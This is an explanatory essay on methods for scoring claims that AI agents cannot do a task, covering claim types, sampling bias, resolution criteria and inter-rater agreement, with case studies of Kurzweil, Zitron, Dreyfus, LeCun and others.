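# How to score claims that AI agents cannot do a task

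## What people mean when they say an AI agent cannot do a task

A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can write text, such as an answer, a summary or computer code. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The software that gives the model its tools, memory, retries and instructions is called its scaffold. In a simple agent, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as opening a page or clicking a button. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the run reaches a limit on time or money.

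When someone says "AI" cannot do a task, it matters whether they mean a model or an agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. One model can run inside many scaffolds, and its answers in a chat window are weak evidence of how an agent built on it will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the inference from a model's answers to an agent's behaviour a "strong and unsubstantiated assumption", partly because a model inside a scaffold receives far longer and messier inputs. That paper is about safety, but the inputs differ just as much when the question is ability.

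A cannot-claim is a statement that an AI system does not, will not or could never do a stated task. Many come from skeptics, who expect less of AI systems than most informed observers do on the question at hand, while optimists expect more. The same person can be a skeptic on one question and an optimist on another. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the writer Cal Newport reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of "overpredictions" about agents and said that "Decade of the Agent" was the more accurate description. That view is skeptical about a single year but fairly hopeful about the decade. Ordinary users also make cannot-claims, such as one who told Fortune (2026) that an always-on agent is "like a toddler that needs to be overseen".

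Governments act on claims that an AI agent cannot do a task. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Bengio, Clare and their co-writers call this the "evidence dilemma". These claims also appear in safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer tries to show that a system is safe enough to use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that these arguments often assume a model probably cannot do harm with a dangerous ability it did not show in testing. If that assumption is wrong, the developer releases the model with too few safeguards.

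Investors also have a lot of money at stake in what agents can do. Meta and OpenAI have announced plans to spend $65 billion and $500 billion, respectively, on computing infrastructure, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital says that agents able to work on long tasks are "functionally AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Businesses deciding whether to use agents are more hesitant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) names doubts about reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to adoption. Researchers may use tasks that agents still fail as their next tests.

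### Four kinds of claim

Some claims that AI cannot do a task are observations about today's systems. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including independent multi-day projects, household work by robot, and mathematical problems that require novel insight. A single success refutes such a claim if the system existed when the speaker made it. If a system released the following autumn solved a mathematical problem of that kind, it would not refute the February claim, but anyone still repeating the claim would be wrong.

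Failures support an observation more strongly the harder the testers tried to get a success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An agent can therefore fail at a task without lacking the underlying competence. For example, it may stop at a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out, although it could have done everything after that. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, call such failures incidental to the ability that a test is meant to measure. Newport describes ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product, spending fourteen minutes on a real-estate website without selecting a value from a drop-down menu. This shows that the product failed on that page on that occasion, but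 it is weak evidence that "agents can't use websites".

A dated forecast is a claim about what will or will not happen by a stated time. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that agents might start to "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. The matching cannot-claim is that no agent would do so by the end of that year. One clear case before the deadline refutes it. This is the only kind of cannot-claim that can be confirmed by waiting, because it comes true if the deadline passes without such a case.

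The wording still has to be precise enough to check. Newport judges that nothing the industry promised for 2025 happened, yet he grants that coding agents had become impressively good. A defender could argue that Altman's prediction came true, since programming is work and software is output. Forecasts without dates are even harder to check. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the forecasts of Zitron, the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across. Luu left out a forecast that a certain company would have to add subscriptions, because without a deadline nobody could ever mark it wrong. Zitron had written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", but readers need dates to check whether he was right.

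Some claims go further and rule out a whole method, saying that language models will never do a task, whoever builds them and however long they take. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the technology, told Newport that the language models underneath today's agents would never be capable of delivering on the industry's promises. "They're building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools," he said. One success by a system that counts as an example of the method refutes such a claim, so the argument tends to shift to which systems count. If a language model succeeds with the help of a calculator, a search engine and a program that checks its answers, a critic can attribute the success to those additions.

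A claim about a method has to be supported mostly by the reason behind it. A good reason implies smaller predictions that people can check in the meantime. Zitron argued in 2024 that models' rate of false statements was as low as it would get, and that their performance had therefore hit a ceiling. Luu scores both the prediction and the mechanism as wrong. If the rate had stayed flat for years while developers spent heavily to lower it, that would have been real evidence for the larger claim, though not proof.

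The last kind of claim is about understanding. Someone watches an agent complete a task and replies that it does not really understand what it did. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument for this position in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside take the replies for a native speaker's. Searle held that the person understands no Chinese, and that neither does a computer running the same rules. Because the argument assumes perfect performance, no success by an agent can refute its conclusion. Failure cannot support it either, since people also fail at tasks they understand. A scorer therefore cannot check such a claim against a record of tasks, though philosophers can still debate it. If the speaker adds a consequence, for instance that an agent without understanding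 will go wrong whenever a hotel changes its cancellation rules, a scorer can treat that consequence as an observation or a forecast.

### Why one success counts for more than many failures

A claim that AI agents will never do a task covers every attempt by every system of the relevant kind, including systems that nobody has built. One counterexample makes it false, but no run of failures proves it true, because a later attempt could still succeed. Luu makes this point about Zitron's statement that progress toward AGI will never happen, which Luu says nobody can ever reliably mark as correct. Barnett and Thiergart describe the same asymmetry in testing, where a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do but no test sets an upper bound.

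Part of the reason is chance. If an agent succeeds with a fixed probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that is still plausible after *n* failures, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 attempts without a success and gets an upper limit of about 2.3%. It takes about 3,000 straight failures to lower the limit to 0.1%, and no number of failures lowers it to zero.

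The arithmetic also covers only the set-up tested, meaning one model in one scaffold with one set of instructions. Failures in that set-up, however many, may reveal little about another. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the test's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory flaw. A later project called Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

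Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. That seems right for dangerous abilities, since a single attacker who finds a better set-up could be enough to cause harm, but it is probably too strict for everyday claims. If several well-funded teams have strong reasons to make an agent succeed at a task and keep failing for years, it is reasonable to lower the odds that an agent will do it. Those odds can become very low even without proof that no agent ever will.

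A success may refute only some versions of a claim that agents cannot do a task. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store, and the app went live. The agent made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. The result refutes "no agent could get an app into the App Store" if the claim allows for one human intervention, but not if it is about agents working entirely alone. One published app also doesn't show that the next would get through.

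Optimists are also protected from being proved wrong when they don't give a date. One success would confirm the claim that "agents will be able to do this some day", but no number of failures would refute it. Luu notes that failed futurists say their predictions came true, only much later than they expected, and that Zitron's defenders call him early rather than wrong. An undated "will" should get no more credit than an undated "never" for not having been refuted.

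### One sentence with many readings

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, mentioned booking hotel rooms among the things that ChatGPT would do for people in 2025. A skeptic might reply, "AI agents can't book a holiday." Whether that is true depends on details the sentence leaves out.

People who say an AI agent can't do a task may mean different things, depending on which facts they hold fixed. The philosopher David Lewis held in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which ones. His example (reproduced in a handout by the philosopher Ted Sider) is that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but that he can't speak it given that he never learned the language. With agents, one person may hold fixed only the trained model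 and ask whether it could do the task with any scaffold, while another may hold fixed the product currently on sale.

The skeptic's sentence leaves at least five things open. Here are two ways of filling them in:

| | An easy version for the agent | A hard version for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | The best agent anyone has built | The free version of one product |
| Task | Reserve a named hotel for two given nights | Plan and book flights, hotel and transfers for a family of four on a budget |
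| Standard | One success in ten attempts | 99 successes in 100, with no mistake that costs money |
| Conditions | Practice copies of websites, with a person entering the card details | Live websites and no help |
| Date | By the end of 2027 | Today |

The five choices are independent, so even these two columns give 32 (2⁵) different claims. A skeptic using the right-hand column and an optimist using the left-hand one can both be correct, and each may think the other has lost the argument. The choice of standard often depends on how serious a mistake would be. The user who compared an agent to a toddler was content to let it scan LinkedIn messages overnight but was unsure about letting it answer customer feedback.

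A fair scorer therefore settles what a claim means before looking at how it turned out. The scorer first chooses which claims to score and turns each one into a test with fixed rules for deciding the outcome. The scorer then sets the success rate that separates "cannot" from "cannot reliably", and decides how much credit an agent earns when it relies on tools, a scaffold, human help or a lot of computing power. Next, the scorer weighs the evidence from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), demonstrations, field trials and adoption figures, then awards points, taking into account how bold or hedged each prediction was and whether anyone has changed the criteria since. If the two sides still disagree, they can bet on the outcome or design another test together.

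## Choosing which claims to score

Almost everyone who comments on AI regularly has been right about some things and wrong about others. A scorer who picks claims after learning how they turned out can therefore make the same person look foolish or far-sighted, even with careful scoring.

The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) collects the mistakes of optimists, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. It labels each entry either "falsified" or "open", with no label for predictions that came true, so every settled entry is wrong. Similarly, someone on r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance quickly, posted a list of the most prominent failures of Ed Zitron, an AI skeptic. Luu, who reviewed Zitron's record after seeing a screenshot of such a post, could not tell whether the poster had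 chosen the examples fairly.

A selection of claims can be lopsided even when nobody is looking for mistakes. The yearly round-up *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates twelve predictions about 2025. The only clearly correct one was Gary Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of a set of test tasks by the end of the year. Most of the others overestimated progress. The round-up calls its selection a "convenience sample" and gives a likely reason for the result: people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Someone who read only this round-up would conclude that optimists are usually wrong, while someone who read only the Reddit list would conclude that skeptics usually are.

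Quoting part of a claim can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The Reddit list included a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked Zitron's post, which said OpenAI would collapse *or* raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. "A or B" is always at least as likely as A alone, so cutting the second half makes the speaker sound bolder than they were. In claims that agents cannot do a task, the missing words are often a condition. "Agents can't book a holiday unless someone checks the payment" is a much weaker claim than "agents can't book a holiday".

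### How one author can score 30% or 70%

Suppose a skeptic writes a weekly newsletter about AI agents. Over a year, the skeptic makes 30 different predictions that readers can check, and 21 come true. One of the nine wrong predictions, that no agent will book a complete holiday before December, appears in 41 issues. The other 29 predictions appear once each.

| What the scorer counts | Right | Wrong | Score |
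|---|---|---|---|
| Each different prediction, once | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| Every statement, including repeats | 21 | 49 | 30% |
| The ten predictions that other people quoted most | 3 | 7 | 30% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but each row measures something different. The 70% is how often the author was right about a new question, which is what most people mean by a track record. Counting every statement gives the chance that a prediction picked at random from the newsletter was true. The score for the ten most quoted predictions shows how well the author's public reputation matches their accuracy on those predictions. For a track record, the scorer should publish the 70% and mention the 41 repeats beside it, because they show how much the author emphasized one mistaken idea.

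A claim repeated with a later deadline counts as a separate prediction and isn't merged with the first. If an author says in January that agents won't manage a task by December, and then says in December that they won't manage it by the following summer, the author has made two predictions. If these were merged, someone could be wrong every year and lose only one point. Luu describes both Zitron and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as making a similar prediction with a later date after the previous one failed.

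The newsletter might also contain 20 predictions that are too vague to check. Leaving them out does not change the 70%, but readers should know that they exist. Only 21 of the author's 50 predictions, or 42%, would be both checkable and correct. An author who finds that precise claims keep failing can protect their score by making vaguer ones, and readers can detect this only if the scorer reports how many claims were excluded.

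Scoring claims before their deadlines is biased against skeptics, because a claim that agents won't do a task by a certain date can be proved wrong before that date but not right. Suppose a skeptic makes forecasts about ten tasks, each saying that no agent will do the task by the end of 2027. Agents do four of the tasks during 2026 and don't do the other six in time. If the scorer counts only the forecasts settled by the end of 2026, the skeptic gets 0 out of 4, but after the deadline the skeptic gets 6 out of 10. An optimist who predicted that agents would do all ten tasks gets 4 out of 4 at first and 4 out of 10 later. The scorer should therefore wait for the deadline and then count every forecast that had it, including those settled early.

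### Scoring only famous people

People usually score commentators they have heard of, and selecting by fame biases the sample. Luu, for instance, picked Zitron because he is so widely cited. Zitron's newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Luu also quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that crisp, extreme positions attract followers and that the attention then pushes the speaker toward more extreme positions. If he is right, the best-known skeptics and optimists will be less careful than the typical ones. Luu names a skeptic with better reasoning and a much smaller audience, who writes as whitequark.

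There is some evidence that more famous experts are not more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts over about twenty years. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday et al., 2011) summarizes his findings that popularity made experts more confident but not more accurate, and that extremists did worse than moderates. Tetlock avoided the problem of choosing claims by setting the subjects the experts made predictions about.

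Scoring people who are famous for their predictions can also overstate their skill. If 1,000 people each make five predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right, and a few may become famous for it. Counting those five predictions would credit them for luck, so the scorer should count only the predictions they made after they became well known.

One way to avoid picking favourites is to use a list that someone else made. In a 2022 review of futurists, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that every one had a poor record. Luu then added a few better predictors from memory for comparison, such as the programmer Steve Yegge (50% correct) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%), and warned that this could introduce bias. The gap between the two groups therefore partly reflects how Luu chose them. Choosing famous predictions does less harm in case studies.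 *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses five well-known predictions to demonstrate tools for analysing predictions, so the five do not need to be representative.

### Fixing the selection in advance

A fair scorer first defines a sampling frame, the set of statements from which to draw claims. The frame might be every forward-looking statement about AI agents in one author's posts between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2025. The author can also supply the frame. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2019) returned to dated predictions he had published a year earlier.

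The scorer writes the rules for including a claim before looking up any outcomes. The rules cover whether to count headlines, jokes, interview answers and posts the author only shared, how precise a claim must be, and when two claims count as the same. Scorers usually know roughly how things turned out, so it helps if two people apply the rules separately and at least one of them doesn't follow the subject. If there are too many claims to check, the scorer can draw a random sample. When the true rate is near 50%, a sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and a sample of 100 has a margin of about 10.

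For every claim, the scorer keeps the full passage, including the surrounding sentences, with its date and a link, so that speakers aren't scored on things they never said. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026) was prompted by someone's assertion that the writer Daniel Miessler had said in 2023 that artificial general intelligence was six months away and that AI was sentient. Miessler doubted he had said either, and had Magnus, an AI assistant, search an archive of more than 3,000 posts and grade every AI prediction he had made since 2016. Using the whole archive rules out cherry-picking, but the grades aren't independent because Miessler built Magnus, as the article discloses.

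Finally, the scorer publishes the excluded claims, with reasons and totals. For example, the scorer might report that the frame held 200 statements, of which 60 were about company finances, 50 were too vague, 40 had not reached their deadlines, 20 were duplicates and 30 were scored. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can then see how much it could change the score. If 15 of the 30 scored claims were right and ten exclusions are in dispute, including those ten would put the score between 15 out of 40 (38%) and 25 out of 40 (63%).

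### Ray Kurzweil: 86%, 42%, 30% or 7%

People have scored the predictions of Kurzweil, an optimist who expects technology to improve at an accelerating rate, very differently. He counted 127 of 147 predictions (86%) as correct, including 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure and cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked an archived copy of that list from the time and found that 7% of the predictions were correct.

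In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong checked predictions about 2009 from one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He first drew ten at random and judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited nine volunteers to assess a full set of 172 statements. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%.

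Some of the disagreement comes from how scorers divide a statement into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. Kurzweil gets one out of two if these are separate predictions, but zero out of one if they are a single prediction.

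Another reader pointed out that predictions often depend on each other. Suppose an author makes ten groups of four predictions, where the last three in each group can only come true if the first one does. Five groups come true completely and five fail completely. If the author counts each successful group as four correct predictions but each failed group as one mistake, the score is 20 out of 25, or 80%, even though only half the predictions came true. The reader suggested that Kurzweil might have counted this way, though nobody showed that he did.

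Of these exercises, Armstrong's has the fairest selection. Using one book and one target year left little room for cherry-picking, and Armstrong published the method and the raw data. The volunteers chose how many statements to assess, which could have given too much influence to those who assessed the most, but averaging by person instead of by assessment made little difference. The two groups were still 12 points apart on the same statements, so selecting claims fairly does not settle how to judge them. Kurzweil's 86% is the least trustworthy figure because he was judging himself. Luu's 7% is a fair reply to Diamandis, who had pointed to the same Wikipedia list, but it depends on one judge and on what Wikipedia's editors chose to include.

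### The Hamilton College study of pundits

In 2011 Donaldson and four other students at Hamilton College published a study of American political commentators and politicians. They started with 22 widely read columnists (ten liberal, ten conservative and two independent) and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on Sunday television talk shows. Two people were in both groups, so the list had 56 names. They drew names at random, replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, and ended up with 26 people.

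The researchers read 20 randomly chosen columns by each columnist from September 2007 to December 2008. For each television guest, they read all the transcripts, or a random 20 if there were more. They identified predictions using a dictionary of phrases that express different degrees of certainty, and two students coded each person before agreeing on a final list. They dropped "if" predictions whose conditions were never met. The score was the number of right predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total and multiplied by ten. The economist Paul Krugman came first with 8.2, from 15 right, one wrong and one hedged. The columnist Cal Thomas came last with –8.7. Six people did significantly better than a coin toss, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 were not significantly different from a coin toss.

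The choice of people and columns was fair, and much more careful than in most scoring of AI commentators. The choice of dates was less fair, because the period covered a single election season that ended in a large Democratic victory, so liberals who predicted that their side would win were right. The students removed every prediction about the November election and found that liberals still did better, but they warned against assuming that this would hold in other years. A reader commenting on Daniel (2011), in *Scoring the pundits*, guessed that conservatives would have come out ahead around the 2010 election.

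Repeated predictions also affected the scores. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend of the Republican candidate John McCain, was wrong 27 times out of 41 and scored –3.4. The students noted that Graham kept finding new ways to say that McCain would win. They recorded which predictions were repeats but scored each one separately. If 20 of the 27 mistakes were the same prediction, merging them would leave 13 right, eight wrong and one hedged, and raise his score to 2.3.

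The columnist David Brooks benefited from a similar effect. He made 13 correct predictions out of 19, and seven of the 13 came from one column about financial regulation. Without that column, his score would fall from 5.8 to 3.3 and he would drop out of the group that the students called "good". The column was included by a random draw, which is fair, but its effect on his score means that 20 columns were too few for a precise ranking. Wheaton (2011), in *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?*, similarly complained that the columnist Kathleen Parker, with only six predictions, ranked above the politician Nancy Pelosi, with 27.

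### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

For the futurists, Luu had read whole books and stopped when an author began to repeat himself. Zitron repeats himself so often that this rule would have stopped the review almost immediately, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed predictions that were impossible to check or almost certain to come true, and scored only those whose outcomes were already known. Luu concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything", in both his predictions and the reasoning behind them.

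Luu made several choices that favoured Zitron. When ChatGPT interpreted a post in a way that made a prediction wrong, and Luu interpreted it differently, Luu removed the prediction from the list. Luu also left out false statements about the present, such as Zitron's claim in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". However, Luu did not give Zitron a point for predicting that OpenAI would collapse or raise more money. This seems reasonable, since a company that is losing money has to do one or the other, and Luu explained the decision openly.

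Luu's selection had no start and end dates, and nobody knows how ChatGPT chose the predictions. A chatbot asked for someone's predictions will probably favour the ones people have argued about most, and those are often the failures. Luu didn't say how many predictions he excluded, and he was the only judge, though he suggested that a team rating the predictions independently would do better. "Wrong on roughly everything" is a believable description of the predictions he looked at, but because of these weaknesses it can't be turned into a percentage for everything Zitron has written.

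One of Luu's criticisms, that Zitron is overconfident, doesn't require a representative sample of claims. Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Someone who speaks with that much certainty should almost never be wrong, so a few such mistakes are enough to show overconfidence.

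That example is about a company's growth, as are several others in the review, including Zitron's statement that Meta was dying. Luu included financial predictions for completeness but was more interested in what AI can do. Anyone using the review to judge claims about what AI can't do should score them separately from the financial predictions, because a person can be wrong about Google's user numbers and right about what its agents can't do.

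When Vanity Fair asked Zitron about wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in two years, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* Better sampling could test that defence. The failures in Luu's review run until November 2025, and Luu found that most later predictions were either impossible to check or not yet due. To see whether Zitron has become more accurate or just harder to check, a scorer could take every prediction from 2024 and every one from 2026, wait for the deadlines, and compare both the scores and the share of claims too vague to check.

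## Turning an informal claim into a test

The claim that AI agents can't book a holiday left five things open: the system, the task, the standard, the conditions (including any help) and the date. To turn it into a test, a scorer has to settle all five and also say who judges the result. These six answers are the claim's resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether it came out true. Each complete set of answers is one reading of the claim.

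The scorer works out what a claim means from the speaker's own text first, and then from whatever the speaker was replying to. Suppose a skeptic wrote in March 2025, in reply to Kevin Weil of OpenAI, "Agents can't book a holiday, and they won't by Christmas." The sentence gives a task and a date. Weil had been talking about ChatGPT, so the skeptic probably meant ChatGPT and not every agent anyone might build. Weil had also mentioned hotel rooms, so the holiday needs a hotel but perhaps not flights. The speaker's later explanations count for less, because by then the speaker knew the outcome.

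That still leaves the success rate, the permitted help and the judge to settle. If the scorer picked one answer for each, that choice could decide the result. It is better to write three readings of the claim: a loose one that counts even a weak performance as success, a strict one that requires a strong performance, and one in between.

| Reading | What would refute the skeptic |
|---|---|
| Loose | At least one holiday booked in ten attempts, with a person correcting mistakes |
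| Middle | At least six in ten, with a person entering only the card details |
| Strict | At least nine in ten, with no help |

Suppose ChatGPT then books seven holidays out of ten when a person enters the card details, and none when it has to pay on its own. The skeptic was wrong on the loose and middle readings and right on the strict one. The scorer reports all three results and says which reading fits the original words best.

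Three readings are usually enough. With many more, almost anyone could find one that suited their side.

It is easy to forget to name a judge. A confirmation email shows that a hotel room is booked, but someone has to decide whether the hotel was a sensible choice. The judge matters most when the standard is subjective, as in the bet about AI-made images between the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor.

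### Do two people read the claim the same way?

As when choosing the claims, two people should interpret each claim separately, ideally without knowing the outcomes. Each should see only the original passage, and they should then report how often they agreed on what it meant.

Suppose two people read 40 claims and decide whether each is about today's systems or about all future ones. They both choose "today's" for 22 claims and "future" for eight, so they agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. Of the other ten, only the first person calls six "today's", and only the second calls the remaining four "today's". Some of their agreement could be luck. The first person chose "today's" for 28 claims (70%) and the second for 26 (65%). Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of the claims.

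Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction is largest when one answer is much more common than the other. If both people say "today's" 90% of the time, chance alone gives 82% agreement, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

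A low kappa usually means that the claims or the instructions for reading them are ambiguous. When two careful people disagree about what a claim means, the scorer can keep both readings.

### Hubert Dreyfus and chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists. The text contains several different claims, but in the popular version of the story, Dreyfus said that computers can't play chess and then lost a game to one.

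Dreyfus was replying to Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Dreyfus pointed out that the program Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, in 35 moves. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." This is an observation about existing programs, and most of it is easy to test, but "amateur" is vague. Dreyfus himself quoted a description of a 1957 program as having played two "passable amateur games".

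He also made a much larger claim. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess among the "complex-formal" ones, which have exact rules but too many possibilities for a computer to check them all. He wrote that significant progress in that area "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and he thought digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. But he allowed that a human player using a machine to work through the alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

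Others simplified the claim. A press item from the time, reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years*, listed Simon's predictions and reported that Dreyfus's paper "says computers can't, and won't". That is a fair summary if it refers to Simon's ten-year deadline. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT researcher Seymour Papert (1968) headed one part of his reply "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus". Without the deadline or the world championship, the claim sounds much bolder.

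In the text itself, Papert separated three assertions: that there is a limit to what AI can achieve, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs could already do. He also objected to asking whether computers can play chess, "yes or no", because some can play to some degree.

In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The game is annotated online as *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*. That one win is weak evidence of the program's strength, but ChessBase reports that the program also beat a player rated 1500 that year and won a Class D prize at a local tournament. Class D covers ratings from 1200 to 1399, so Mac Hack played at the level of a local club player.

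| Reading of Dreyfus in 1965 | Result |
|---|---|
| No existing program plays amateur chess | Not refuted by Mac Hack, which came later |
| No computer will be world champion by November 1967 | Correct |
| Programs won't get much better than they are now | Refuted by 1967 |
| No digital computer will ever beat the best players | Refuted, after more than twenty years |

Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues scored the same paper in *AI prediction case study 2*. They were impressed by how much Dreyfus, an outsider, had got right, including that decent chess computers were "still a long way off", but they faulted him for taking his predictions to extremes. Whether the chess prediction was right depends on what "decent" means, since Mac Hack reached club level within two years. They also quote Dreyfus as writing that the boundary "may be near", but the 1965 text has "is near". This small change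 makes him sound less certain than he was, which is a good reason to score claims from the original text.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that achievements in AI were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss this because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit. They are right that his later statement doesn't change what he wrote, though he did keep returning to the narrower question of whether forecasts about AI had come true. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) started from Simon's forecasts and said it was "high time" to compare them with reality.

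One reader of the case study suggested replacing "never" with a series of fixed periods. The claim that no computer would beat the best players was then right for ten and twenty years, but wrong for thirty. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes a claim from the same era that already had a time limit. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no chess computer would beat him within ten years. He won in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7. Because Levy had named the opponent, the task and the date, nobody had to work out what he meant.

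### Yann LeCun's table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will obviously move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as "GPT 5000".

In the remark, the object on the table is an example of a general phenomenon, physical common sense, which is the everyday knowledge of how things move, fall and break. The remark also includes a claim about a method, that nobody can make a machine intelligent by training it purely on text, because text contains only a tiny part of what there is to know about the world.

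By the end of 2022, GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could say that the object moves with the table. This refuted LeCun's example and counts against his reason, since the model must have got the information from text somehow, even if it isn't written out on any page. An optimist who quotes the example is therefore right that LeCun made a specific prediction and that it failed quickly.

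A scorer needs new questions to test the phenomenon, because a developer could have trained the model on the famous question, or the model could have read people discussing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander gave a newer model questions published by Gary Marcus that earlier GPT models had got wrong. He kept Marcus's exact wording, but also tried a similar question each time to make sure that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples by hand. For LeCun's table, the variations could include a ball that rolls off, a table with a wobbly leg, or someone whipping away the tablecloth. If a model answered the original question correctly but failed on half of 50 new variations, that would refute the claim about the original example but not the claim about the phenomenon.

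Marcus made a similar distinction in his own defence in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, writing that developers had fixed some of his examples but "the general problems have not" gone away. That can be true, and a scorer should check whether it is before treating a fixed example as a refutation of the general claim. But critics usually pick examples that seem especially clear, so when an AI system later gets one right, the general claim loses some support and the critic should become less confident in it.

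"Physical common sense" could mean answering written questions about everyday objects or acting in the physical world. Today's models can answer a wide range of such questions, so LeCun's claim looks wrong under the first reading. It looks much better under the second, because the *International AI Safety Report* still listed household work by robots among the things AI couldn't do in February 2026. LeCun has kept to the second reading. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

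No model has refuted the claim about text-only training. LeCun later supported it with a calculation, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. A large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly the same amount of data through the eyes, at about a megabyte per second. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The calculation shows that children get a lot of data from seeing, but not that they need all of it. The claim may never get a clean test, because the leading developers now train their models on images as well. If one of those models reached human-level intelligence, LeCun could say that it hadn't learned from text alone.

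### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts

Forecasters can save everyone this work by specifying the details themselves. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions, two in each of five categories. For each category, she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

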